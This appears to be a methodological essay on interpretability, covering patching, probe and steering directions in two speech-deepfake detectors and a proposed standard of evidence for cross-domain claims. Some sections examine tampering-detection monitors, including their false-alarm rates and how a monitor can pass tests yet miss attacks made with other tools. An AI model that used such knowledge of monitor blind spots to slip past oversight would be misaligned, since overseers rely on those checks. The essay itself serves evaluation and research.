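To find out which branch carries the answer, Gavin_Lee replaced a branch's whole activation with one from a clip of the other class. The matched control was a random activation with the donor's mean and standard deviation. These are the effects after subtracting the control:

| | Spectral branch | Temporal branch |
|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 0.312 | 0.306 |
| SSL-AASIST | 0.008 | 0.250 |

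In SSL-AASIST's temporal branch, the raw effect was 0.895, but the random-activation control alone had an effect of 0.645, which leaves 0.250. Nearly three quarters of the raw effect therefore did not depend on the donor's class. Subtracting the control reduced the ratio between the two branches' effects from 128 to 31, so the effect was still much larger in the temporal branch.

The control-subtracted effects of 0.306 and 0.250 don't establish that the temporal branch matters less in SSL-AASIST. If the effect is a change in probability, it can't exceed 1, and the random activation alone produces an effect of 0.645. The real donor adds 0.250 of the remaining 0.355, or 70% of it. Subtracting the control corrects for the higher baseline but not for the smaller range left above it. The order of the branches within SSL-AASIST is much more reliable, since the spectral branch has almost no effect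 whether or not the control is subtracted.

"Inverts" is also a slightly strong word for this result. AASIST has no preference and SSL-AASIST has one, so nothing has reversed.

The result also doesn't show that SSL-AASIST relies on timing. In AASIST, the two branches summarise the same map, one along frequency and the other along time. In SSL-AASIST, the vector for each moment comes from a transformer that has already processed the frequencies and the surrounding speech, so the temporal nodes can carry evidence about frequency. The branches occupy matching positions in the two architectures, but the temporal branch doesn't carry the same kind of information in both.

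The balance between branches may also depend on which fakes are in the test set. In *Interpreting Multi-Branch Anti-Spoofing Architectures*, Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) studied AASIST3, a later relative. They trained a separate classifier on summaries of AASIST3's activations to identify which of 13 methods had produced a fake clip, then measured how much each component contributed to that classifier's predictions. The spectral module contributed more than the temporal one for ten methods and less for three. For one method, the spectral contribution was 1.50 and the temporal 0.94; for another, they were 1.05 and 1.59.

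These figures describe what the added classifier used, so they don't show what AASIST3 itself relies on. But they raise the possibility that AASIST's near tie is an average over fakes that favour different branches. Reporting the patching effects separately for each method would settle this. Gavin_Lee proposes AASIST3 as the next model to audit, partly because interventions could check these contributions.

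### A probe direction that does nothing

A linear probe's direction is the one along which its score rises fastest. Researchers sometimes assume that pushing an activation along that direction will change the model's answer. Gavin_Lee tested this assumption in AASIST's spectral branch, where a probe distinguished real speech from fake with 98.8% accuracy.

The comparison was with a simpler direction, the average activation for fake clips minus the average for real ones. Adding this class-mean direction to real clips lowered the probability of "real" from 0.997 to 0.015. Subtracting it from fake clips raised the probability from 0.107 to 0.885. Pushes of equal size on real clips gave very different results:

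| Direction of a push of size 3 | Probability of "real" |
|---|---|
| Class-mean | 0.033 |
| Probe | 0.997 |
| Random | 0.999 |

The usual explanation is that a probe favours directions with little variation within each class. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance $\Sigma$, and $d$ is the difference between their averages, the best linear probe has the direction

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}d.$$

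Take an invented activation with two uncorrelated coordinates. The class averages differ by 3 on the first and by 1 on the second, and the standard deviations within each class are 3 and 0.5. Then

$$d = (3,\ 1), \qquad w \propto \left(\tfrac{3}{9},\ \tfrac{1}{0.25}\right) = (0.33,\ 4).$$

The probe puts most of its weight on the second coordinate, where the classes are two standard deviations apart instead of one. Suppose the later layers use only the first coordinate. A push of length 1 along $d$ changes that coordinate by 0.95, but the same push along $w$ changes it by 0.08. The probe then has what *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) calls dead weight, a large weight on a direction that barely affects the network's output.

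The cosine between the two directions doesn't reveal the problem. It is 0.39 in the invented example and was 0.391 in AASIST, far above the average of 0.090 for random directions, so a researcher who looked only at the cosine would conclude that the probe had found roughly the right direction.

The cosine is a reason for some caution about calling the probe's direction inert, though. A push of 3 along it includes a push of 3 × 0.391 = 1.17 along the class-mean direction, which needed 2.12 to flip the answer. A direction that was weak rather than inert might therefore also fail to flip it. The stronger evidence that the direction is inert is that the probability didn't move. If the log-odds fell in proportion to the push, 1.17 would have lowered the probability from 0.997 to about 0.93.

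Gavin_Lee repeated the test at other sites and recorded how large a push each direction needed:

| Site | Change attempted | Class-mean direction | Probe direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST, spectral branch | Real to fake | 2.12 | Never flipped |
| AASIST, temporal branch | Real to fake | 1.05 | 2.66 |
| AASIST, input to final layer | Real to fake | 0.68 | 1.31 |
| SSL-AASIST, temporal branch | Real to fake | 1.26 | 2.29 |
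| SSL-AASIST, temporal branch | Fake to real | 0.80 | Never flipped |

The class-mean direction needed the smaller push every time, but the probe's direction failed completely in only two of the five cases. At the input to SSL-AASIST's final layer, random directions also flipped the answer, so Gavin_Lee discarded that test. In SSL-AASIST's spectral branch, neither direction ever worked.

Every probe in these tests was 98.8–99.8% accurate, including the one in SSL-AASIST's spectral branch, so probe accuracy doesn't distinguish the two models' spectral branches. However, patching and pushing change the answer in AASIST's spectral branch and have almost no effect in SSL-AASIST's.

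Push sizes aren't directly comparable across models, because a push of size 1 may be large relative to the activations in one model and small in another. The sizes 1.05 and 1.26 therefore don't show that AASIST's temporal branch is easier to influence. Dividing the push sizes for the probe's direction and the class-mean direction at the same site removes the units. The probe's direction was about 2.5 times weaker than the class-mean direction in AASIST's temporal branch and 1.8 times weaker in SSL-AASIST's.

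### The same split in language models

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) ran a more systematic test on three language models. The models' activations differ greatly in scale, with an average variance within a class of about 0.01 per dimension in the Llama model and 4,000–7,000 in the Gemma model. Sadeghi and Becker therefore scaled each push so that every direction disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount.

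They also tested directions between the two extremes:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}d.$$

A small $\lambda$ gives a direction close to the ideal probe, and a very large one gives the class-mean direction. In the two-coordinate example, setting $\lambda$ to the average variance, 4.625, gives a direction that moves the first coordinate by 0.73 per unit of push. That is much closer to the class-mean direction's 0.95 than to the probe's 0.08.

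In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the direction that steered truthfulness or sentiment best was closer to the class-mean end than the direction that probed it best. An intermediate direction steered sentiment 27–56% more strongly than the class-mean direction, but that advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts for probing and steering matched. Sadeghi and Becker calculated their probes from the formula instead of training them, so the result supports the explanation but doesn't show how often trained probes fail.

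They then transferred directions from one model to another using linear maps fitted on neutral text. Transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe. In 11 of 12 pairs, the class-mean direction kept a smaller share of its steering effect than the probe kept of its performance, although nine pairs were inconclusive by the criteria they had set in advance. This suggests that directions for detecting a concept may transfer between models better than directions for steering it.

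The two directions can also nearly coincide. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared class-mean directions with logistic-regression directions in a Llama and a Qwen model. The average cosine was 0.99 and 0.98 for compassion, and 0.94 and 0.80 for honesty. At a cosine of 0.99, the choice between them can hardly matter. How misleading the probe's direction is therefore depends on the model and the concept, so researchers have to test it in each domain.

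### Alarms on harmless recordings

Gavin_Lee also built monitors meant to detect deliberate tampering. Each one measures how far an activation lies from those of ordinary clips and raises an alarm if that distance exceeds a threshold. Gavin_Lee set the thresholds on untouched recordings, then tested the monitors on 13,685 clips with harmless changes. About 87% had added noise, and the rest were compressed as MP3s or resampled.

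The false-alarm rate was 73% in AASIST and 2.5% in SSL-AASIST. These figures come from different sites, the input to the final layer in AASIST and the pooled temporal nodes in SSL-AASIST. Matching the sites doesn't remove the gap:

| Site | AASIST | SSL-AASIST |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled temporal nodes | 84% | 2.5% |
| Input to the final layer | 73% | 6.3% |

None of these clips contains deliberate tampering, so the true amount of the construct is zero in both models. The monitor's scores differ anyway, which is a zero-point failure, or a lack of scalar invariance. Compression may really move AASIST's activations more than the other model's, but the same threshold rule still doesn't give an alarm the same meaning in both models.

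If all harmless changes caused the same shift, setting the thresholds on processed audio would correct it. The shift looks fairly equal at the input to AASIST's final layer, where the false-alarm rates were 72.7% for noise, 75.5% for MP3s and 75.8% for resampling. But at AASIST's front end, the rates were 3.0% for noise and 90.3% for MP3s. That is closer to differential item functioning, and a threshold set on noise alone would fail on compressed speech.

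The choice of site could also reverse the comparison. In all 24 transformer layers of SSL-AASIST's front end, the monitors raised alarms on every harmless clip. Someone who tested only those layers would conclude that SSL-AASIST was the worse model to monitor.

### An exact comparison in the final layer

The final layer allows a comparison without patching or a trained probe. Let $v$ be its weights for "real" minus its weights for "fake". The average difference in the model's score between real and fake clips is then a sum over the five blocks:

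$$\text{gap} = \sum_{b=1}^{5} v_b^\top\left(\bar{h}_b^{\text{real}} - \bar{h}_b^{\text{fake}}\right).$$

Here $\bar{h}_b$ is the average activation of block $b$ for clips of one class. The total gap was 20.46 in AASIST and 18.60 in SSL-AASIST, but the contributions were very different:

| Share of the gap | AASIST | SSL-AASIST |
|---|---|---|
| Maxima | 8% | 62% |
| Averages | 63% | 31% |
| Stack node | 29% | 7% |

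Gavin_Lee has good reason to trust this inversion most. The decomposition is exact in both models, subtracting the class averages removes any fixed offset, and taking shares removes the units, so the difference must come from the models rather than the measurement. It was also much larger than the variation between training seeds. Someone who had studied only AASIST might have reported that the stack node carries 29% of the decision with 0.04% of the parameters, and presented this as a fact about the architecture.

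The temporal maxima contribute 6.42 of SSL-AASIST's total, so the spectral maxima must contribute about 5.1, or 27%. Yet patching the spectral branch earlier in the network had almost no effect. The two results are compatible because later layers mix the branches and can carry temporal information into the spectral nodes. The decomposition is exact, but it shows only which numbers the final layer uses, not where their information came from. It also doesn't show whether the front end, the training noise or the changes to the back end caused the difference between the two models.

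### Why the detectors fail on new recordings

Both detectors performed much worse on ASVspoof5, a newer collection of recordings. In a sample of 2,000 clips, AASIST rejected 70.2% of the real speech and SSL-AASIST rejected 57.6%. To find the cause, Gavin_Lee probed the 160 numbers that the final layer takes as input, then tried two simple fixes on separate test clips.

| | AASIST | SSL-AASIST |
|---|---|---|
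| Probe's AUROC on familiar data | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Probe's AUROC on new data | 0.859 | 0.996 |
| Original error | 37.4% | 28.7% |
| Error after moving the threshold | 28.9% | 4.2% |
| Error after refitting the final layer | 23.0% | 3.0% |

AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random pair of clips, one real and one fake, in the right order. SSL-AASIST still ranked the clips well, but their scores had shifted, so moving the decision threshold removed 85% of its errors. This is another zero-point failure, this time between two datasets in the same model. AASIST had lost information before the final layer, and no new threshold could recover it.

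The probe's location affected this diagnosis. Refitting AASIST's final layer removed 39% of the errors. A probe on the spectral branch, which the final layer can't read directly, had an AUROC of 0.881 on new data, which would have suggested that refitting could remove 48%.

An outside benchmark casts some doubt on SSL-AASIST's ranking. The model's error rate on the audit's sample was 4.20% with the threshold set so that both kinds of error occurred at the same rate. *W2V2-AASIST*, a benchmark page for the same design, reports 16.25% on 680,774 ASVspoof5 clips. Chance can't explain a gap that large in a sample of 2,000, so the clips or some part of the set-up must have differed. If the higher figure is more typical, moving the threshold would leave far more errors than the audit suggests.

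SSL-AASIST may also have had an advantage on ASVspoof5, because its front end's pretraining data included the collection that the real speech came from. Gavin_Lee recommends testing on In-the-Wild, a set of celebrity recordings that avoids this overlap. On that set, SpeechAntiSpoofingBenchmarks' *AASIST* reports an equal error rate of 43.01%, close to guessing, while *W2V2-AASIST* reports 11.22%. SSL-AASIST's lead therefore doesn't depend entirely on the overlap. But a misplaced threshold isn't its only problem on In-the-Wild, because its error rate is 11% even with a well-placed one.

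## A standard of evidence for cross-domain claims

Gavin_Lee reports that the direction that controls the answer transfers between the two speech detectors. This means only that each detector has such a direction, though a reader could easily take it to mean that the effect is equally strong in both.

Researchers could avoid this ambiguity by saying which of the four claims below they are making. This grading is our proposal, and nobody has tried it on a range of studies. Each claim needs its own evidence as well as the evidence for the claims above it.

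| Claim | Minimum evidence | What would refute it | Wording it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The method runs | All settings, plus correct results on cases where the set-up fixes the answer | A score that the set-up makes impossible | "Patching this block restored 30% of the gap in the image model" |
| 2. It finds the corresponding structure | Units matched before anyone sees the scores, and results above matched controls in each domain over several reruns | No such unit in one domain, or a control that scores as high | "The block carries some of the answer in both models" |
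| 3. It orders cases alike | Scores that rise with the true value in each domain, on cases whose order is known, under every reasonable setting | A known order that comes out wrong in one domain | "The block matters most for colour in both models" |
| 4. Its scores are comparable in size | Anchors at several true values, with matching scores in both domains, within bounds set in advance | Equal true values whose scores differ by more than the bounds | "The block matters half as much in the image model" |

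Two quick checks can test the first claim. Patching a run with its own activations should change nothing, and replacing a whole layer's activations with the donor's should reproduce the donor's output. The brain-to-speech study failed the second check.

For the second claim, the choice of control matters more than the number of controls. The evidence for Quirke's arithmetic heads looked convincing until the control used a different prompt with the same operation as the donor.

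The third and fourth claims are about the method, so comparing ordinary models can't establish them. If a text model and an image model rank six tasks differently, the cause may be the models rather than the method. Planted networks separate these two causes. In the invented example earlier, the text and image scores both rose with the true share of the answer, which supports the third claim, but they didn't match, which refutes the fourth. A researcher with good reason to trust the fitted lines on ordinary models could use them to convert the scores to a common scale before comparing them, and should then publish the conversion with the scores.

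### When only some items pass

If a method works for most tasks but fails for one, the researcher should name that task, give the evidence of the failure, and limit the comparison to the remaining tasks. With six tasks, for example, the researcher may claim only that the result holds "on five of the six tasks".

Excluding a task has to be justified by evidence other than the disagreement itself. In the invented comparison of text and images, dropping size raises the rank correlation from 0.943 to 1, so a researcher who dropped it would report perfect agreement. Dropping it would be justified if, on planted networks, the image score for size didn't change with the true share. Kim and Kim had a similar reason for leaving out their solar power data, which were mostly flat. Even then, readers should see the result with and without the excluded item.

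If something has clearly failed but nobody can tell which items are responsible, the researcher should fall back to a weaker claim.

### What other proposals add

Most recent proposals for stricter reporting cover claims about a single model. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) proposes that papers list the conditions under which an experiment would establish the cause it names. For activation patching, one condition is that the patch doesn't activate a parallel route that is normally idle. Authors would also say in the abstract whether their claim is causal and name the strategy behind it. For each main assumption, they would give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a finding that would count against it, and explain what happens to the conclusion if the assumption fails.

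Lin and Liu found no dedicated section on such assumptions in ten papers, and two coders found none in a further 30. The second result adds little to the first, because the coders read only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, and couldn't have seen a section in the main text. From the same material, they judged that 19 to 26 of the 30 papers offered a validation score, such as a circuit's faithfulness, as causal support without stating the assumptions. The range depends on how one settles the coders' disagreements, and their agreement on this question was only moderate (a kappa of 0.43, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

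A paper that makes a cross-domain claim should also disclose that it assumes invariance. Lin and Liu don't include this among their examples of assumptions for patching, so a paper could follow their protocol for a text model and an image model and still compare scores in different units.

Bugaud's Predict–Intervene–Validate pipeline mainly protects against choosing the claim after seeing the data. It starts with a blind prediction, followed by controlled interventions and then a test under new conditions with every setting frozen. In a study of small recurrent networks, thresholds registered in advance rejected 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses. But frozen settings can mislead when the architecture changes. The robot models π0.5 and X-VLA, for example, needed different SAE settings. It seems safer to freeze the rule for choosing settings and apply it to anchors in each domain.

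Another common demand is that interpretability claims be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. The refuting results in the table are one way to make a claim falsifiable. Predictive success is weaker support for a cross-domain claim, because a score can predict behaviour well within each domain even if its units differ between domains.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) quantifies the uncertainty in a patching score. It defines the score as an average over a stated set of inputs and interventions, then calculates an interval for that average that stays valid however often researchers check the results and whenever they stop. For a 13-head IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small, the method needed 102 samples to establish an average restored fraction of at least 0.90, compared with 1,875 for a cruder bound.

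Average agreement depends heavily on the interventions. Asiaee compressed a network that recognises handwritten digits, then swapped internal values between images in both the original and compressed networks. When each retained value had a 10% chance of being swapped, one compressed version agreed with the original 99.0% of the time. At 50%, it agreed 68.9% of the time. If interventions are more severe in one domain than in another, equally good explanations could show a similar gap.

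The method also needs scores between 0 and 1, so Asiaee clips restored fractions, setting those below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1. Clipping can give an irrelevant component a positive average. Suppose such a component scores −0.1 on half the prompts and 0.1 on the other half. Clipping raises its average from 0 to 0.05. In a noisier domain where the scores are −0.4 and 0.4, the clipped average is 0.2. The interval would be valid for the clipped average in each domain, but the two averages wouldn't be comparable. Asiaee accepts that the method reliably estimates a chosen score but can't show that the score captures the right causal structure.

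*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) starts from two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right but that their methods made their results impossible to compare. The paper proposes a public platform for replications, negative results and criticism, from which researchers would gradually develop guidelines. These are meant to be "guides, not doctrines", and the early examples, such as running every method on null baselines, don't include pass marks. We see a good reason to want such a platform, because our grades are more specific and so more likely to need correcting.

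*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that when components don't match across models, researchers look for what stays constant at a more abstract level. For example, two models may carry out the same algorithm with different heads. This approach could rescue some comparisons that fail at the second claim, but vague descriptions fit almost any pair of networks, as Sun and Toneva's bound implies. The paper also makes dependence on measurement the starting point for every inference, but gives no procedure for telling a change in the instrument from a difference between models.

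### One head in two kinds of attention

A published comparison of attention designs shows how the standard works in practice. To read from other positions, an attention head compares a query with a key at each position, then averages the values stored there, giving more weight to the positions whose keys match best. For query head $i$,

$$\text{head}_i = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_i K_{g(i)}^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V_{g(i)},$$

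where $g(i)$ is the set of keys and values it uses and $d$ is the length of a query. In multi-head attention, every query head has its own set. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one, and in multi-query attention they all do. Sharing saves memory. *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (2026) calculates that storing the keys and values of one token takes 512 KiB in LLaMA 7B, which doesn't share them, and 128 KiB in Mistral 7B, which does.

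Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, set the outputs of single attention heads to zero in six language models. They tested heads at three depths in each model, on 30 problems with correct answers, and reported the head that changed the most answers. That head changed 43–63% of answers in the models they call multi-head and 20% in those they call grouped-query. They conclude that the two designs distribute computation differently, and that findings from multi-head models may not transfer to grouped-query ones.

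Three of the six labels are wrong:

| Model | Label in the study | Actual design | Highest share of answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Multi-head | Grouped-query | 63.3% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | Multi-head | Multi-head | 46.7% |
| Gemma-1-2B | Multi-head | Multi-query | 43.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | Multi-head | Grouped-query | 43.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Grouped-query | Grouped-query | 20.0% |
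| LLaMA-3.2-3B | Grouped-query | Grouped-query | 20.0% |

*Global Ranks Survive, Selected Heads Shift* (2026) lists 12 query heads and 2 key-value heads per layer for Qwen-2.5-1.5B. Google's report, *Gemma* (2024), gives the first Gemma 2B model a single key-value head. Of the six models, only SmolLM2 is multi-head, with 32 query heads and 32 key-value heads in its configuration file on Hugging Face. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) correctly lists both Qwen models as grouped-query but makes a similar mistake with Llama-3.2-1B, calling it multi-head although it has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads.

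With the labels corrected, the grouped-query models range from 20% to 63.3%, and the only multi-head model falls inside that range, so the reported contrast disappears. Models with heavier sharing don't have lower rates either. Qwen-2.5-1.5B has six query heads per key-value head, LLaMA-3.2-3B has three, and Gemma-2-2B has two.

The comparison would have been unsound even with correct labels. With 30 problems, rough 95% intervals are 27–61% for a rate of 43.3% and 10–37% for a rate of 20%, so they overlap even before allowing for the choice of the most damaging head. The highest rate also tends to rise with the number of heads tested, which was 24 in Gemma-2-2B and 96 in SmolLM2 if each depth was one layer. Setting outputs to zero can disturb the rest of the network, and there was no matched control. Usama and Chang say the rates reflect a head's general importance, not a specific role in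 getting answers right. When they instead removed the directions a probe used to predict correctness, an average of 5.5% of answers changed in both groups as labelled.

The results support the first claim, that the method runs, but not a claim about attention designs. A fair wording would be "in six models, switching off one query head changed up to 20–63% of answers".

### What would decide the question

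The test sets one query head's output to zero in every design, but other heads may still use the same keys and values. In a multi-head model no other head does, while in a grouped-query model the rest of the group does. If those heads can partly make up for the missing one, the test will underestimate how much the answer depends on the group's shared keys and values, and the group may be the better unit to test.

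Software can hide this difference. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) notes that the TransformerLens library copies the key and value weights for each query head, so that heads are numbered the same way across architectures. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) repeats the shared weights of Qwen2-0.5B to analyse it the same way as GPT-2 Small. Copying establishes the first claim, that the code runs, but it doesn't make the heads equivalent units. *Global Ranks Survive, Selected Heads Shift* at least states that its measure treats each query head as a unit.

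A deciding test needs pairs of models that differ only in how many key-value heads they have. *MobileLLM* (2024) shows that this is feasible. Cutting the key-value heads from 16 to 4 left accuracy about the same in a model with 125 million parameters, and lowered it by 0.2 points in one with 350 million. With several such pairs, a researcher could do the following:

1. Replace each query head's output, in every layer, with its output on another prompt. Use only problems that both models in a pair answer correctly.
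2. In the grouped-query model, do the same to all four heads of one group, and to four heads from four different groups. In the multi-head model, use random sets of four.
3. Compare average damage as well as the maximum, with equivalence bounds set in advance.

Single heads may matter less in the grouped-query models, while removing a whole group does more damage than removing four heads from different groups. In that case, heads within a group probably compensate for one another, and the low single-head score comes from the choice of unit. If both kinds of set also matter less than random sets in the multi-head models, the grouped-query models probably do spread the work more widely. If single heads matter equally in both models of each pair, key-value sharing doesn't explain the differences between the six published models.

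### Similar activations before the decision

Usama and Chang also compared activations across 14 models using linear CKA, which is 1 when two models' activations for the same inputs differ only in rotation and overall scale. They split each model at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model's answer would be correct. Average similarity was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. They infer that findings about how models process input should apply to other architectures, but findings about late reasoning circuits probably won't.

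The first half of that inference is weak because pairs of untrained models scored 0.864, higher than the 0.612 that trained pairs scored overall. High similarity before the decision may therefore come largely from the shared architecture and inputs. The second half is also uncertain because the study elsewhere reports a similarity of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. Neither figure shows whether patching or probing measures the same thing in two models, because CKA compares only activations.

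### Cost and the shortage of models

Meeting this standard is usually practical for the weaker claims. Checking six configuration files would have been enough to prevent the mistaken comparison of attention designs. Testing every head in Qwen-2.5-1.5B on 30 problems takes 28 × 12 × 30 = 10,080 runs, compared with 1,080 for three layers. That is feasible for a small model, and Asiaee's intervals can reduce the number of runs when scores vary little.

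The objection is stronger for the third and fourth claims. Testing them requires planted networks, and building a matched pair for text and images would be a project in itself. Few groups can do that at present, so most cross-domain papers should stop at the second claim. I don't think this loses much, because a claim that two models both use a component is often the interesting part.

Few large models are comparable, because they differ in training data, size and much else at once. But researchers can make small matched models, as *MobileLLM* did and as Bugaud did with 300 new networks. Pairing also lets a small sample provide stronger evidence. If six independent pairs all differ in the same direction, a two-sided sign test gives p = 2/64, or 0.03, whereas comparing the three text models with the three image models considered earlier could never give a p-value below 0.10.

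Converting an existing model is another option. *Towards Economical Inference* (2025) fine-tunes SmolLM models and Llama2-7B to use a different attention design that compresses keys and values. This holds most of the model's history constant, but the converted model may keep patterns it learned under the old design, so the comparison could understate the effect of training with the new one from the start. Results from small pairs may not hold in large models. Even a well-matched pair of text and image models has to differ in training data.

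### When a practical test is enough

A tool can be useful without its score meaning the same thing everywhere. Lin and Liu answer a similar objection, that interpretability is engineering, by allowing papers to describe their results without causal language. Similarly, the claim "the monitor caught 95% of the attacks on the image model" can be true even if the monitor's score means something different on other models.

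A practical test is enough when a claim is about how well a tool works in one domain and researchers can check the outcomes there. For example, they can test a monitor that detects tampering without establishing what its distance score measures. They would set the threshold on recordings from the new domain, then count missed attacks and false alarms on separate recordings. If the monitor catches 300 out of 300 independent attacks, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is about 1% for attacks like those in the test.

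This is not enough when someone reuses the old threshold or treats a lower score as evidence that one model is safer than another. In Gavin_Lee's two detectors, the same threshold rule gave very different false-alarm rates on harmless recordings. It is also not enough when the event is too rare to collect examples, because the case for the monitor then depends on what its score means. If the test attacks all came from one editing program, a monitor could pass by detecting traces of that program, then miss attacks made with another.
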